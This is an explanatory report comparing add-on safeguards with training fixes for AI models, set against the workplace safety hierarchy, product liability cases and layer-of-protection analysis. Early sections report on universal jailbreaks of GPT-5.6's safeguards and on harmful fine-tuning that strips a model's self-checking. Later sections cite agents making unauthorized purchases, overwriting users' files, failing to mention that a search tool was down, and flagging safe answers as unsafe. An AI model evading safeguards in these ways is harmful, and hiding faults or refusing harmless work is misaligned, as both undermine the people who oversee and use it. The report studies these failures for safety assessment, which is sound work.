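Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the most effective jailbreak let the largest model complete 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. The completion rate fell to 10% with an early version of the safeguards switched on, and to zero after further changes. This is good evidence that an added safeguard can stop an attack that would otherwise work, but the zero applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI had already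 studied.

Independent tests in 2026 found large differences in strength between developers, with some safeguards holding throughout, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

More intensive testing can give a different result. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the safeguards' exact rules and the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI dealt with each jailbreak they reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. An auditor should ask how long the testers had, what they could see, and whether the safeguards changed afterwards.

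### Classifiers in published safety arguments

Developers rely on these classifiers to justify releasing a model at all. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its release rules, allows it to deploy more dangerous models if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In 2025, the company hoped that classifiers would meet this condition for models that could help people with basic scientific training make weapons. It launched Fable 5 with very broad safeguards because, it said, waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

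OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed barriers along the whole chain. Besides the classifiers, it lists trained refusals, action against suspicious accounts, and special access for vetted users. It trained the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same inputs. Anthropic also presents its classifiers as one layer among several, so neither company claims that a checker is enough alone.

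A classifier can also be added to fix a failure after deployment. Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to US export controls. It returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

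These safeguards make a model harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because the classifiers blocked some test questions or sent them to a weaker model. Rerouting could also undermine a factual guarantee. If a pharmacist's question about a toxic dose went to the weaker model, the hospital's calibration cases would not cover the model that answered.

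## Do training fixes do better than patches?

Training fixes aim to prevent the model errors that checkers try to catch. In tests OpenAI published in 2025, a newer model without web browsing made fewer false statements than an older one with it. But the two models differed in much more than their training against false answers, and an even older model did slightly better than the newer one on two of the three tests.

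Training fixes also have weaknesses. Further training can undo them, and a new version of a model is sometimes less accurate than the one it replaces.

### How training reduces false answers

Much of this work happens after pretraining. In preference alignment, for example, raters can mark the more accurate answer as better. OpenAI trained GPT-4 against hallucination partly with data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that, on internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world and 29 points higher at staying faithful to a supplied text. GPT-4 was also more capable overall, so the data from earlier models may explain only part of the gain.

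Developers can also reward a model for admitting uncertainty. They have it answer many questions, score each answer, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer, the model should learn to say that when its answer would probably be wrong.

Another option is to remove unreliable text from the pretraining data. Web text contains many errors, and models repeat some of them, so this should help, but it can't solve the whole problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-trained base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should still produce some false statements even if every statement in its training data is true.

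Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Anyone can take the probability that the model gives to a plausible statement and call the statement valid if the probability is above a cutoff. Suppose the classifier is tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and gets a share *m* of them wrong. Then the model's own output satisfies

error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the classifier can only guess, so *m* is close to 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero and the bound is close to 100%. A related result is easier to apply. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least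 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Why models go on guessing

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never give a wrong answer, so later training could remove many errors by teaching the model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring.

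They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and should abstain. Under the usual scoring it can expect 0.6 points and should guess. To match the WardAssist limit of 1 wrong dose in 2,000 answers, the hospital would set *t* at 0.9995, and the penalty would be 1,999 points.

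Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under their scoring rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But GPT-5's results fit their explanation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the August 2025 version was right 46% of the time and wrong 49%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The model therefore declined to answer only about 5% of the questions.

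### The closest head-to-head tests

To compare patches and training fixes fairly, researchers would patch one copy of a model, retrain another and test both on the same cases. The closest experiments here compare different models and concern harmful requests and unauthorized actions instead of false answers.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to check its own output for safety. They inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each short passage of the pretraining text and used the same format in later training. The finished model stops when it labels its own output unsafe. They compared it with SafeLM, a model of the same size and design whose developers had filtered and rewritten its training data. SafeLM comes with its own decoding patch, SafeBeam.

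The experimenters then fine-tuned both models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After this attack, SafeLM complied with more than 75% of the harmful requests in a separate test, and with more than 60% when SafeBeam was running, while the self-checking model complied with 7%.

The self-checking model had help at inference time, so its result isn't a clear win for training. The experimenters added a marker to the prompt to start the self-check. They also mixed about 30 of each model's original training examples into the attack data, which only a provider that controls the fine-tuning can do. Without the marker and the mixed-in examples, the self-checking model complied with 79.5% of the requests.

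Li and colleagues also tested whether the pretraining stage mattered by training another model that saw the verdicts only in later training. That model recognized 80.4% of unsafe responses, compared with 91.2% for the model that saw verdicts at both stages. The model trained at both stages also retained its self-checking better after harmful fine-tuning, which quickly erased the behavior in the other model. The comparison included no model that saw verdicts only in pretraining, so it shows only that using both stages works better than using the later one alone.

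OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares an added instruction with a newer model. The instruction, a confirmation policy, lists when the model must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI gave both models deliberately ambiguous office tasks and counted how often something unintended happened.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
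| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the failure rate of Sol, the older model, but Astra, the newer one, had a lower rate without the policy than Sol had with it. The policy was most effective against unauthorized transactions, where it cut Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate without the policy was 6.8%, so adding the policy to Sol reduced these transactions nearly as much as switching to Astra. The policy was less effective against data leaks, where Sol's rate fell only from 14.1% to 8.8% and Astra's stayed at about 4%.

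Even this patch relies on training, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow confirmation policies that a developer supplies.

### Web browsing or a newer model?

The best available comparison for false answers comes from OpenAI's 2025 evaluations of GPT-5. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and o3, its previous reasoning model, both with and without browsing. The table gives average hallucination rates on FActScore and on two sets of LongFact questions, which ask for long factual answers about concepts or particular objects.

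| Model | Browsing | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking cut rates by 81% to 85%, while turning on browsing for o3 cut them by 24% on concepts, 35% on objects and 76% on FActScore. On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking without browsing also beat o3 with browsing.

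The benefits of browsing and changing the model roughly multiply. On FActScore, browsing alone cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7%, and changing the model alone cut it to 3.7%. If each had the same proportional effect when combined with the other, the error rate with both would be about 0.9% (5.7% × 3.7 ÷ 24.2). The measured rate was 1.0%. The same calculation gives 0.8% and 0.9% on the LongFact tests, where OpenAI measured 0.7% and 0.8%.

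Browsing still helped the newer model, but there was much less error left to remove. On FActScore, its benefit fell from 18.5 percentage points to 2.7, so a developer can't assume that a patch will help a newer model as much as it helped an older one.

However, o3 was an unusually weak baseline. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o had error rates of 0.9% on concepts, 1.1% on objects and 5.6% on FActScore, so it slightly beat gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact tests. GPT-4o's own replacement, gpt-5-main, had rates of 0.8%, 1.3% and 6.9%, the last two being worse than GPT-4o's. Much of gpt-5-thinking's apparent gain may therefore be a recovery from o3's high error rate. On real ChatGPT questions with browsing on, gpt-5-main did better than GPT-4o. OpenAI found at least one major error in 11.6% of its answers, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

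OpenAI's figures also don't isolate the effect of training against false answers, because a new generation of models can also differ in size, data and reasoning ability.

Browsing is also partly a training fix. OpenAI trained *WebGPT* (2021), an early browsing model based on GPT-3, using feedback from people who were told to favour reliable sources. WebGPT repeated fewer common misconceptions than GPT-3, which its developers attributed to both this preference and the search engine's filtering. With only a prompt to be helpful, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions in TruthfulQA. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, although it sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

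In independent tests, newer models and web search both reduced errors. On *HalluHard* (2026), a difficult benchmark of multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.2 hallucinated substantially less than GPT-5, and larger GPT-5 models did better than smaller ones. Web search cut one error rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 28.1% to 6.4%, but another fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Longer reasoning, also an inference-time change, did not consistently help.

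### Fewer false claims, but not always better answers

Developers report errors per claim or per answer, and the two rates can differ greatly. The hospital's safety claim uses the per-answer rate. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 7.3% of its answers contained a major error. This gap is unsurprising, because an answer with seven claims, each with a 1.1% chance of being wrong, has about a 7% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.989^7).

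Error rates from different tests are not comparable. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, about four times the rate AIgazine gives for what appears to be the same model. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* puts the model's hallucination rate at 1.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations.

OpenAI has since tested new models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5. But the share of answers with any error fell only slightly, so the answers were not much safer for a pharmacist to rely on.

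Later releases did better on whole answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports that the new version of Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access graded the answers. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in the conversations that users had flagged. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the Astra card how it ran its tests.

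Anthropic's results show that a more knowledgeable model can also give more wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, a test without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for abstaining, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed with *t* = 0.5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error. A student might prefer the newer model, but the hospital would probably want the one that abstains more.

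An earlier release, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for factual recall on the same benchmark but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### What a training fix can break

Training changes the weights behind every answer, so a fix for one fault can cause another. After OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to handle sensitive conversations better, its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% and its right answers fell from 46% to 44%. These changes are small and may partly be noise. The relative increase was larger in AIgazine's figures, where major errors rose from 7.3% of answers for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

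The August 2026 update that cut Sol's factual errors also lowered some of its safety scores. On difficult prompts, Sol scored 0.914 for avoiding disallowed sexual content, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901. In live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. For sexual content, it relied on an additional safeguard outside the model, so a patch compensated for a loss in training.

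Removing training data can leave a model without useful knowledge, such as the drug side effects a hospital would need it to know. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of invented drugs, where the only harmful requests were those asking how to cause an injury. When they removed the text that answered such requests directly, the model could still work out answers from the remaining facts, and a jailbreak succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome reduced successful jailbreaks almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

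Training can also make a model too cautious. In Li and colleagues' comparison of training stages, adding verdicts to pretraining caught more unsafe responses, but the share of flagged responses that were actually safe rose from 2.3% to 5.1%. This isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safety fix. Li and colleagues trained their self-checking model further on school maths problems. When they removed the added marker and the mixed-in safety examples, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to about 21%. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A vendor's accuracy figures may therefore not hold after a hospital fine-tunes the model on its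 own records.

A fix may also work mainly on cases like those used to develop it, which could explain why GPT-5.6 improved more on reported errors than on errors in general. Developers can check for this by testing on cases kept out of training. In its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

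Finally, a training fix can be slow to reach users. When OpenAI released the August versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, the July versions remained in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work, so some people using a model called GPT-5.6 Sol did not get the improvement in accuracy. By contrast, OpenAI keeps its confirmation policy in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, partly so it can update the policy quickly.

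### Training a patch's effect into the weights

Developers can sometimes use a patch first and later train the model to behave the same way without it. OpenAI did this to stop coding models from overwriting users' changes to files. It had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing the task correctly.

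OpenAI calls the score of 0.83 slightly lower, but it means about 40% more overwrites. However, the protection no longer depends on a developer including the right instructions. The models also differ in other ways, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the drop came from replacing the instructions with training.

Li and colleagues did something similar with a checker. They trained a larger model on text containing verdicts from a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the larger model learned to make such judgments itself. Developers can also train the effects of steering or contrastive decoding into the weights. In each case the developer has to test the new model, because it may not reproduce everything the patch did and may have learned the patch's mistakes.

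Training can also prepare a model for when a patch fails. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, but disabled the search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave out that the tool wasn't working. If the hospital's handbook search broke down, a model trained to report the fault would be safer than one that gave a dose from memory without saying so.

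## Why do safety rules put redesign before added protection?

Safety rules for workplaces, machines and medical devices put removing a hazard through design first, adding protection such as a guard second, and warning people third. Guards rank below design because they can break and because people remove them or switch them off. The ranking seems to favour training fixes over patches, but every version of it has exceptions, and some patches may count as design.

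### Design, guard, warn

*The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) describes the ranking as a priority scheme for product hazards, in which guarding is the next choice if a safer design isn't feasible.

The workplace version has five levels, set out in *Hierarchy of Controls* by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. A print shop with harmful solvent fumes could drop the process that uses solvents (elimination), switch to plant-based inks (substitution), install ventilation (engineering controls), rotate jobs so each worker breathes in less (administrative controls), or hand out respirators (personal protective equipment).

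European law makes the order binding on machinery manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires them to apply three principles "in the order given". They must first eliminate hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise risks through "inherently safe" design. They must then take "the necessary protective measures in relation to risks that cannot be eliminated", and finally tell users about the risks that remain after all safeguards.

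For medical devices, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets a similar "order of priority". Manufacturers must "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture", then add protection where appropriate, including alarms, and then provide warnings and any training that users need. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, uses the same order, as BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains. (BSI is the UK's national standards body.)

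### A tyre with a clear warning

US product liability law reaches a similar result through lawsuits. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that courts can choose to follow, treats a product as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". According to the official commentary, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

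The Texas Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this combination and showed a worker being thrown into the air. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches too.

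Goodrich argued that a tyre could not be defective if it was safe for anyone who followed the label. The evidence showed that the steel wire in the tyre's edge could break at 60 pounds per square inch, while a stronger type would hold until at least 130. Competitors were using the stronger wire by the early 1980s, years before Goodrich made this tyre. One of Goodrich's engineers agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

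The court voted five to four to uphold the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. It held that a jury may weigh a warning label along with other factors, but that the label does not settle the matter. The dissenting justices thought the warning should settle it in this case.

### A meat grinder with all three safeguards

*Romero v. ITW Food Equipment Group, LLC*, a 2013 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns a commercial meat grinder sold in 1967. Inside it, a large turning screw pushed the meat towards a rotating knife. The opening above the screw was about 4.8 by 3.9 inches at its narrowest, wide enough for a hand to reach the screw.

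- **Design.** An engineer testifying for the injured worker proposed an opening no more than 2.5 inches across. He called this "intrinsically safe", because it would keep fingers away from the screw without a guard.
- **Protection.** The machine had a guard fixed to a removable feed pan. The pan pressed down a switch, called an interlock, and the motor would not run unless something held the switch down.
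- **Warning.** The manufacturer's records called for two labels telling users not to run the machine without the guard and the interlock.

In 2009, Waldimir Romero was using the grinder at a restaurant in Washington. He had learned from a co-worker to remove the pan when grinding chicken, apparently because grease made it awkward to use, and the guard came off with the pan. He held the switch down with a bowl of chicken. He slipped, his hand went into the screw, and he lost the hand. The machine had no label at the time, and the two sides disputed whether it had ever had one. When Romero later saw the label's text, the only word he could read aloud was "Warning".

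The narrower opening would have worked without the pan, the switch or the label. But the court excluded the engineer's opinion on the design because he had not analysed how the change would affect a machine built to grind 60 pounds of beef a minute. The opening he proposed would have had about a third of the original area. A 1985 study had found that narrowing a similar opening from 2.5 to 2 inches cut capacity by 36%, the same as the reduction in area. Without his testimony the design claim failed, and only the warning claim could go to trial.

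### Why added parts are less dependable

Many workplaces disable safeguards as Romero's did. According to a survey of 840 safety specialists in German companies, reported in EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), more than a quarter of machines had manipulated safeguards, which caused about 10,000 injuries a year. Managers mostly tolerated the practice.

An earlier German report, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), examined why and how often workers disable safeguards. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, experts consulted for the report estimated that safeguards were bypassed, permanently or at times, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. One motive was to make work simpler or faster. This figure and the lower one in the later survey are both based on specialists' estimates, so the difference is weak evidence that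 the problem has shrunk.

NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls highest because they work "without significant human interaction". A respirator protects only people who wear it correctly every time. The best engineering controls are part of the original equipment, stop users from interfering with them, and don't make the work harder. Romero's guard was part of the original equipment, but he could easily remove it, and it got in his way.

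The European Union's machinery rules include requirements meant to limit these weaknesses. Guards must "not be easy to by-pass", and if part of an interlocking guard fails or is missing, this must stop the machine or prevent it from starting. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

Inference-time patches can fail in the same ways. The old ward app, for example, bypassed the hospital's dose checker. A checker that blocks many harmless questions also gives staff a reason to work around it, much as the greasy feed pan did in the restaurant.

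### When redesign is not required

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the ranking a useful rule of thumb, "not a scientific principle". Each text limits it differently.

| Text | When something less than full redesign is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Workplace hierarchy (NIOSH) | Employers may use protective equipment while developing better controls, or when other controls can't reduce exposure enough |
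| Machinery rules (European Union) | The state of the art makes the objective impossible to meet, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible |
| Medical device rules (European Union) | Reducing the risk further would worsen the balance of benefit and risk |
| ISO 14971 (BSI) | The residual risk meets the acceptance criteria, or further control is not practicable and the benefits outweigh the risk |
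| Restatement (Texas Supreme Court) | No alternative design is reasonable, given factors such as production cost, durability, repair and appearance |

Of these tests, only the Restatement's expressly lists production cost. The two European tests refer to what is technically possible and to the device's benefit, so a manufacturer who skipped a redesign just to save money would have a weaker excuse under their wording.

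The difference between the medical device rules and ISO 14971 could also affect a safety claim. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, a consultancy's guide, points out that the standard lets a manufacturer stop once a risk is acceptable, even if it could be lower, whereas the regulation requires every risk to be as low as possible. Suppose both applied to WardAssist and the hospital considered 1 wrong dose in 2,000 answers acceptable. The hospital could stop there under the standard, but under the regulation it would still have to consider whether a better-trained model could lower the rate without making the assistant less useful.

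Some products can't work without a hazard. A meat grinder needs a moving blade, and the European Union's machinery rules allow operators to reach moving parts when the work requires it, as long as guards limit access to the parts they need to reach. Under the Restatement, an adequate warning is normally enough if no safer design is reasonable. ISO 14971 is stricter. According to BSI, if the benefits don't outweigh the remaining risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients), or abandon it. The hospital's claim is already restricted in this way, since it covers only adult patients.

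A redesign can also create new hazards. Goodrich argued that the stronger wire would let a mismatched tyre survive fitting and then blow out on the road. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that a manufacturer need not adopt a design that brings equal or greater dangers, but Goodrich's witnesses could not name anyone injured by such a blowout. NIOSH advises employers to compare the risks of a substitute with those of the original. Training fixes need the same comparison. For instance, OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual errors but lowered some of the model's other safety scores.

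### What counts as design in an AI system?

None of these texts deals with language models, although the EU's AI Act has its own version of the ranking. To apply the ranking to WardAssist, an assessor has to decide which parts of the assistant are design and which are protection. A notice telling pharmacists to verify every dose is clearly a warning, but retrieval is much harder to classify.

One option is to count training the model's weights as design and anything added at inference time as protection. The European Union's machinery rules give some support to this, because they define a safety component as a part whose failure endangers people but which "is not necessary in order for that product to function". The definition includes software, and the official list of examples includes components that use machine learning. WardAssist can still answer questions without its dose checker,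 so the checker resembles a safety component, although the legal definition covers only parts sold separately. Retrieval fits the definition less well, because a product meant to answer from the hospital's drug handbook can't do so without searching it.

An assessor could instead **treat the whole product as the design**, including even the dose checker. The hospital's pharmacists use WardAssist, not just the model's weights, and the search has been part of WardAssist from the start. US tort law uses "design" this broadly. In one of the Restatement's examples, a worker loses a foot in a garbage truck's compactor, and the truck's design may be defective because it lacks a safety guard.

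But the European ranking separates guards from inherently safe design even when the manufacturer builds in both. BSI likewise describes some protective measures as part of a device's design. So building retrieval into the architecture isn't enough to put it in the top category.

The assessor could also ask **whether the hazard remains**. BSI says inherently safe design "ensures that a hazardous situation cannot occur". If WardAssist could only display entries copied directly from the handbook, it could not invent a dose, even with the model's weights unchanged. It could still show the wrong entry, so it would be inherently safe only against invented doses. With ordinary retrieval, the model can still misstate the handbook or answer from its training data, so the hazard remains and retrieval works more like protection.

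By this test, some training fixes look like protection too. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data comes closer to elimination, though a model may still work some of it out, as in the experiment with invented drugs. But under the European Union's machinery rules, the design step also includes minimising risks that can't be eliminated, so training that makes wrong doses rarer arguably counts as design.

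The boundary between redesign and added protection can be blurred even for physical products. BSI lists electrical equipment with live parts that nobody can touch as inherently safe, and it lists covers against electric shock as protection. But a cover is one way to make live parts impossible to touch, so it could fit either category.

Looking at the hazard seems the best of the three approaches because it follows from the reasons for the ranking. An assessor can ask whether the dangerous output is still possible, and what would have to fail, or who would have to act, for it to reach a pharmacist. The location of the fix still matters for the second question, because an application like the old ward app could bypass a handbook-only display but not a fix in the weights.

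Whether redesign is feasible also depends on who makes the safety claim. The vendor can retrain the model, so it would need a reason for offering only a patch. The hospital can't retrain the model, but it could rent a safer one, in line with NIOSH's recommendation to look for ways to eliminate or substitute hazards when selecting new equipment.

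## How much credit do engineers give an added safeguard?

When redesign leaves some risk, engineers add safeguards and decide how much credit to give each one, meaning how large a reduction in risk an assessor may count for it. In chemical plants, an ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A purpose-built safety system can get more credit if its owner can show that it rarely fails. A safeguard gets no credit if the fault that starts the accident also disables it, and it loses its credit if nobody keeps testing it.

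Reviews of British fuel depots found that analysts often broke these rules. The method also works poorly for software faults and sabotage, which don't happen at random.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the standard textbook followed in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were principal authors of that textbook, review how engineers use LOPA in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. They estimate that engineers have carried out several million of these analyses.

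An analysis covers one accident scenario at a time and starts from an initiating event. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes this as an event that could lead to the accident if nothing stopped it. The analyst estimates how often the event happens per year, then assigns each safeguard, or layer, a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with the company's limit.

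Suppose a control fault lets pressure build up in a vessel once in ten years. An interlock, which shuts off the feed automatically, fails once in ten demands. A relief valve, which vents the excess pressure, fails once in a hundred. The expected frequency of harm is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose the fault is a pressure sensor that reads too low, and the interlock relies on the same sensor. The interlock will fail every time this fault occurs, so its probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.1 and it gets no credit. The expected frequency rises tenfold to 0.001 per year, although the plant has the same equipment.

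Initiating events can also be human errors. In an example from Chambers, a fuel depot fills a tank 50 times a year and staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, so the error occurs 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year. If several initiating events can lead to the same accident, the analyst should add their contributions. In the pressure example, a second fault that also occurred once in ten years and had the same two layers of protection would double the expected harm to 0.0002 per year. Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one initiating event, which can make a plant seem to need less protection than it does.

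### What counts as a layer

Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote four conditions from the European standard for process plants. A layer must be

- specific, meaning designed to prevent or limit one hazardous event
- independent, with no potential for a shared cause to defeat it and another layer
- dependable, because its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures
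- auditable, so that people can regularly check that it works

To receive credit, a safeguard must also be independent of the initiating event. The consultancy Primatech points out that the same safeguard can therefore count in one scenario but not in another.

A layer includes everything it needs to do its job. Chambers and Pearson found that many studies described an alarm layer as a level detector and an alarm, leaving out the operator who has to respond and the valve that stops the flow. Any of these can fail, so the layer's failure probability should account for all of them.

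The relief valve in the example may have a similar problem. Many relief valves have block valves beside them, and if someone leaves a block valve closed, the relief valve can't vent the vessel. Bridges and colleagues report that when several companies compared the two risks, the relief valve itself failed in 0.1% to 2% of demands, but a block valve had a 1% to 4% chance of being closed, even with a tag saying it must stay open. The committee behind a 2015 handbook therefore set the failure probability of such a relief valve at 0.1. A site can claim a lower figure only if independent audits show that staff leave the block valve closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if the site installs something more reliable than a tag. For the example plant, using 0.1 instead of 0.01 would again raise the expected harm tenfold.

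### Integrity levels and the cap on ordinary controls

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes two standards for automatic safety systems. IEC 61508 is the general one, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both sort these systems into four safety integrity levels. The table gives the bands for systems that act only when something goes wrong, from IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current first part of IEC 61511.

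| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 times |

The ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day, falls below level 1. The analyst can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, unless the company designs and manages it to the same standard as a safety system. The analyst also can't assume that it causes a dangerous failure less than once in about 11 years. Under the standard, the analyst can count only one layer based on ordinary controls if the control system started the problem, and no more than two otherwise.

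The interlock in the example fails once in ten demands, which is the lowest failure rate a plant can claim for an ordinary control system. To claim one failure in 50 demands, the plant would have to build and run the interlock as a level 1 safety system.

If a plant needs its automatic systems to reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10,000, the standard calls for the plant to reconsider the process, including whether it can remove or reduce the hazard at its source. The analysis then returns to the design-first ranking.

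Bridges and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating these levels is too generous, because it counts instrument failures but not people leaving the system switched off or miscalibrating several sensors. They say that, as a result, a system rated level 3 on paper can be level 1 in practice.

### One cause, two failures

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two safeguards at once. The failure of a shared sensor is one example, but separate equipment can share weaknesses too. IEC notes that material that plugs relief valves may also plug sensors, and does not treat a backup controller as independent of the main one, partly because the two run the same built-in software.

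Even a small share of failures with a common cause can account for most of the times two safeguards fail together. Suppose a plant has two interlocks and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each interlock's failures came from a shared cause, such as a technician who miscalibrates both sensors, both would fail together about once in 1,000 demands. A third interlock with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

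Analysts sometimes hide such overlaps by counting one safety system as two independent ones. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that did this with a system that had two sensors, two valves and a single controller. The calculated risk fell, but a controller fault would still have disabled both supposed systems.

### Why credit lapses without retesting

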